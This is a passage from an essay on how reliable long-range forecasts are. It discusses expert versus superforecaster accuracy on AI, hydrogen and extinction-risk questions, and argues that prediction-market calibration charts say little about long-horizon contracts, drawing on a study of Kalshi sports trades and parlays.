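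The experts did worse on green technology, where they again expected more change than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts may simply have expected more to happen in their own fields. That would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, and it might also raise their estimates of extinction.

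The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. This is fair evidence against a strong link in either direction, but it can't exclude a modest one. Even with scores for all 169 people, chance would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15. Luck on the 38 questions also makes any real link look weaker. If half of the variation in accuracy were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2.

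The finding removes one common argument for the lower estimates, that superforecasters hold them and have the best records. Within the tournament, people with better records on near-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction risk than the others.

The institute launched a standing panel of 339 specialists in November 2025, and in 2026 it reported that experts were still underestimating AI progress. As with bets on explosive growth, this finding is relevant to catastrophe only for people who think faster progress raises the risk.

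More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. When probabilities are this small, one answer is much stronger evidence than the other, even on a question where people will be alive to see either answer. Another question will not separate the groups whatever the answer, because both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

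In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. This is a better use of short-term questions than calculating a general accuracy score, because participants say in advance how each answer would change their beliefs. It still measures only how their beliefs should change, not whether either side was right to begin with.

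Political forecasts offer a rare record over decades. In a study published in 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where specialists had no advantage over shorter periods either. So forecasters can show skill up to 25 years ahead on some subjects. But both kinds of event had happened many times before, and forecasters could learn from the earlier cases.

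### What a market's calibration figures cover

Prediction markets have far longer records than any forecaster, with many thousands of settled contracts. A platform can publish a chart showing that events priced at 5 cents happened 5% of the time, but this is weak support for its price on a disaster that may be years away, because most of those contracts settled quickly and the few long-running ones hardly affect the average.

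Suppose 2,000 contracts on a platform cost 5 cents each. Of these, 1,950 settled within a month, and 5% of those events happened. The other 50 were about events years away, which happen only 1% of the time. The overall frequency is 4.9%, so the calibration chart looks almost perfect, although the distant contracts were priced five times too high. Long waits for payment can cause this kind of error. Contracts on extinction would make the chart look even better for anyone who sold them, because people could only ever record a "no".

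Such figures can rest on forecasts made only hours or minutes before the outcome, as sports contracts show. Moshrefi's *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) studied about 23 million Kalshi trades made between early March and mid-May 2026, all on who would win games in the main North American basketball, baseball and ice hockey leagues. It grouped the trades by the time left until the market closed, normally at the end of the game. Prices matched results very well when between 30 minutes and four hours remained, but not in the last ten minutes, when teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

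Moshrefi suggests that traders on the losing side panic near the end and pay too much for the other team. But that would make favourites too expensive, and in her data they were too cheap. Grouping trades by how long before the close they were made may explain part of the pattern. A team that is behind has to draw level to have a chance, which often sends the game into extra time. Trades made before extra time then fall further from the close, so trades in the last ten minutes come mostly from games without a comeback. Traders could not have known at the time which games those would be.

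A price of 40 cents meant something quite different with five minutes left than with an hour left, on the same platform and often in the same game. The study put all trades made more than four hours before the close into a single group. A reader could not use such a study to judge whether a 4-cent price on a war in 2035 is accurate.

The number of trades also makes the record look larger than it is. Judging by their usual schedules, the three leagues can't have played more than about two thousand games in those weeks, and every trade on a game depends on the same result. Two thousand games are plenty for testing a price of 50 cents, but fewer than the 3,000 independent cases needed, according to the earlier table, to test a probability of 0.1%. Hardly any game starts with odds that long anyway.

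Moshrefi also studied parlays, contracts that pay only if several teams in different games all win. If the games are independent, a parlay should cost the product of the separate prices. Kalshi's parlays cost more than that, and the excess grew with the number of games, even when the separate prices were well calibrated. Many forecasts of catastrophe have the same structure, because several things have to go wrong in turn. A platform or forecaster can have an excellent record on the individual steps and still greatly overestimate the probability of the whole chain.
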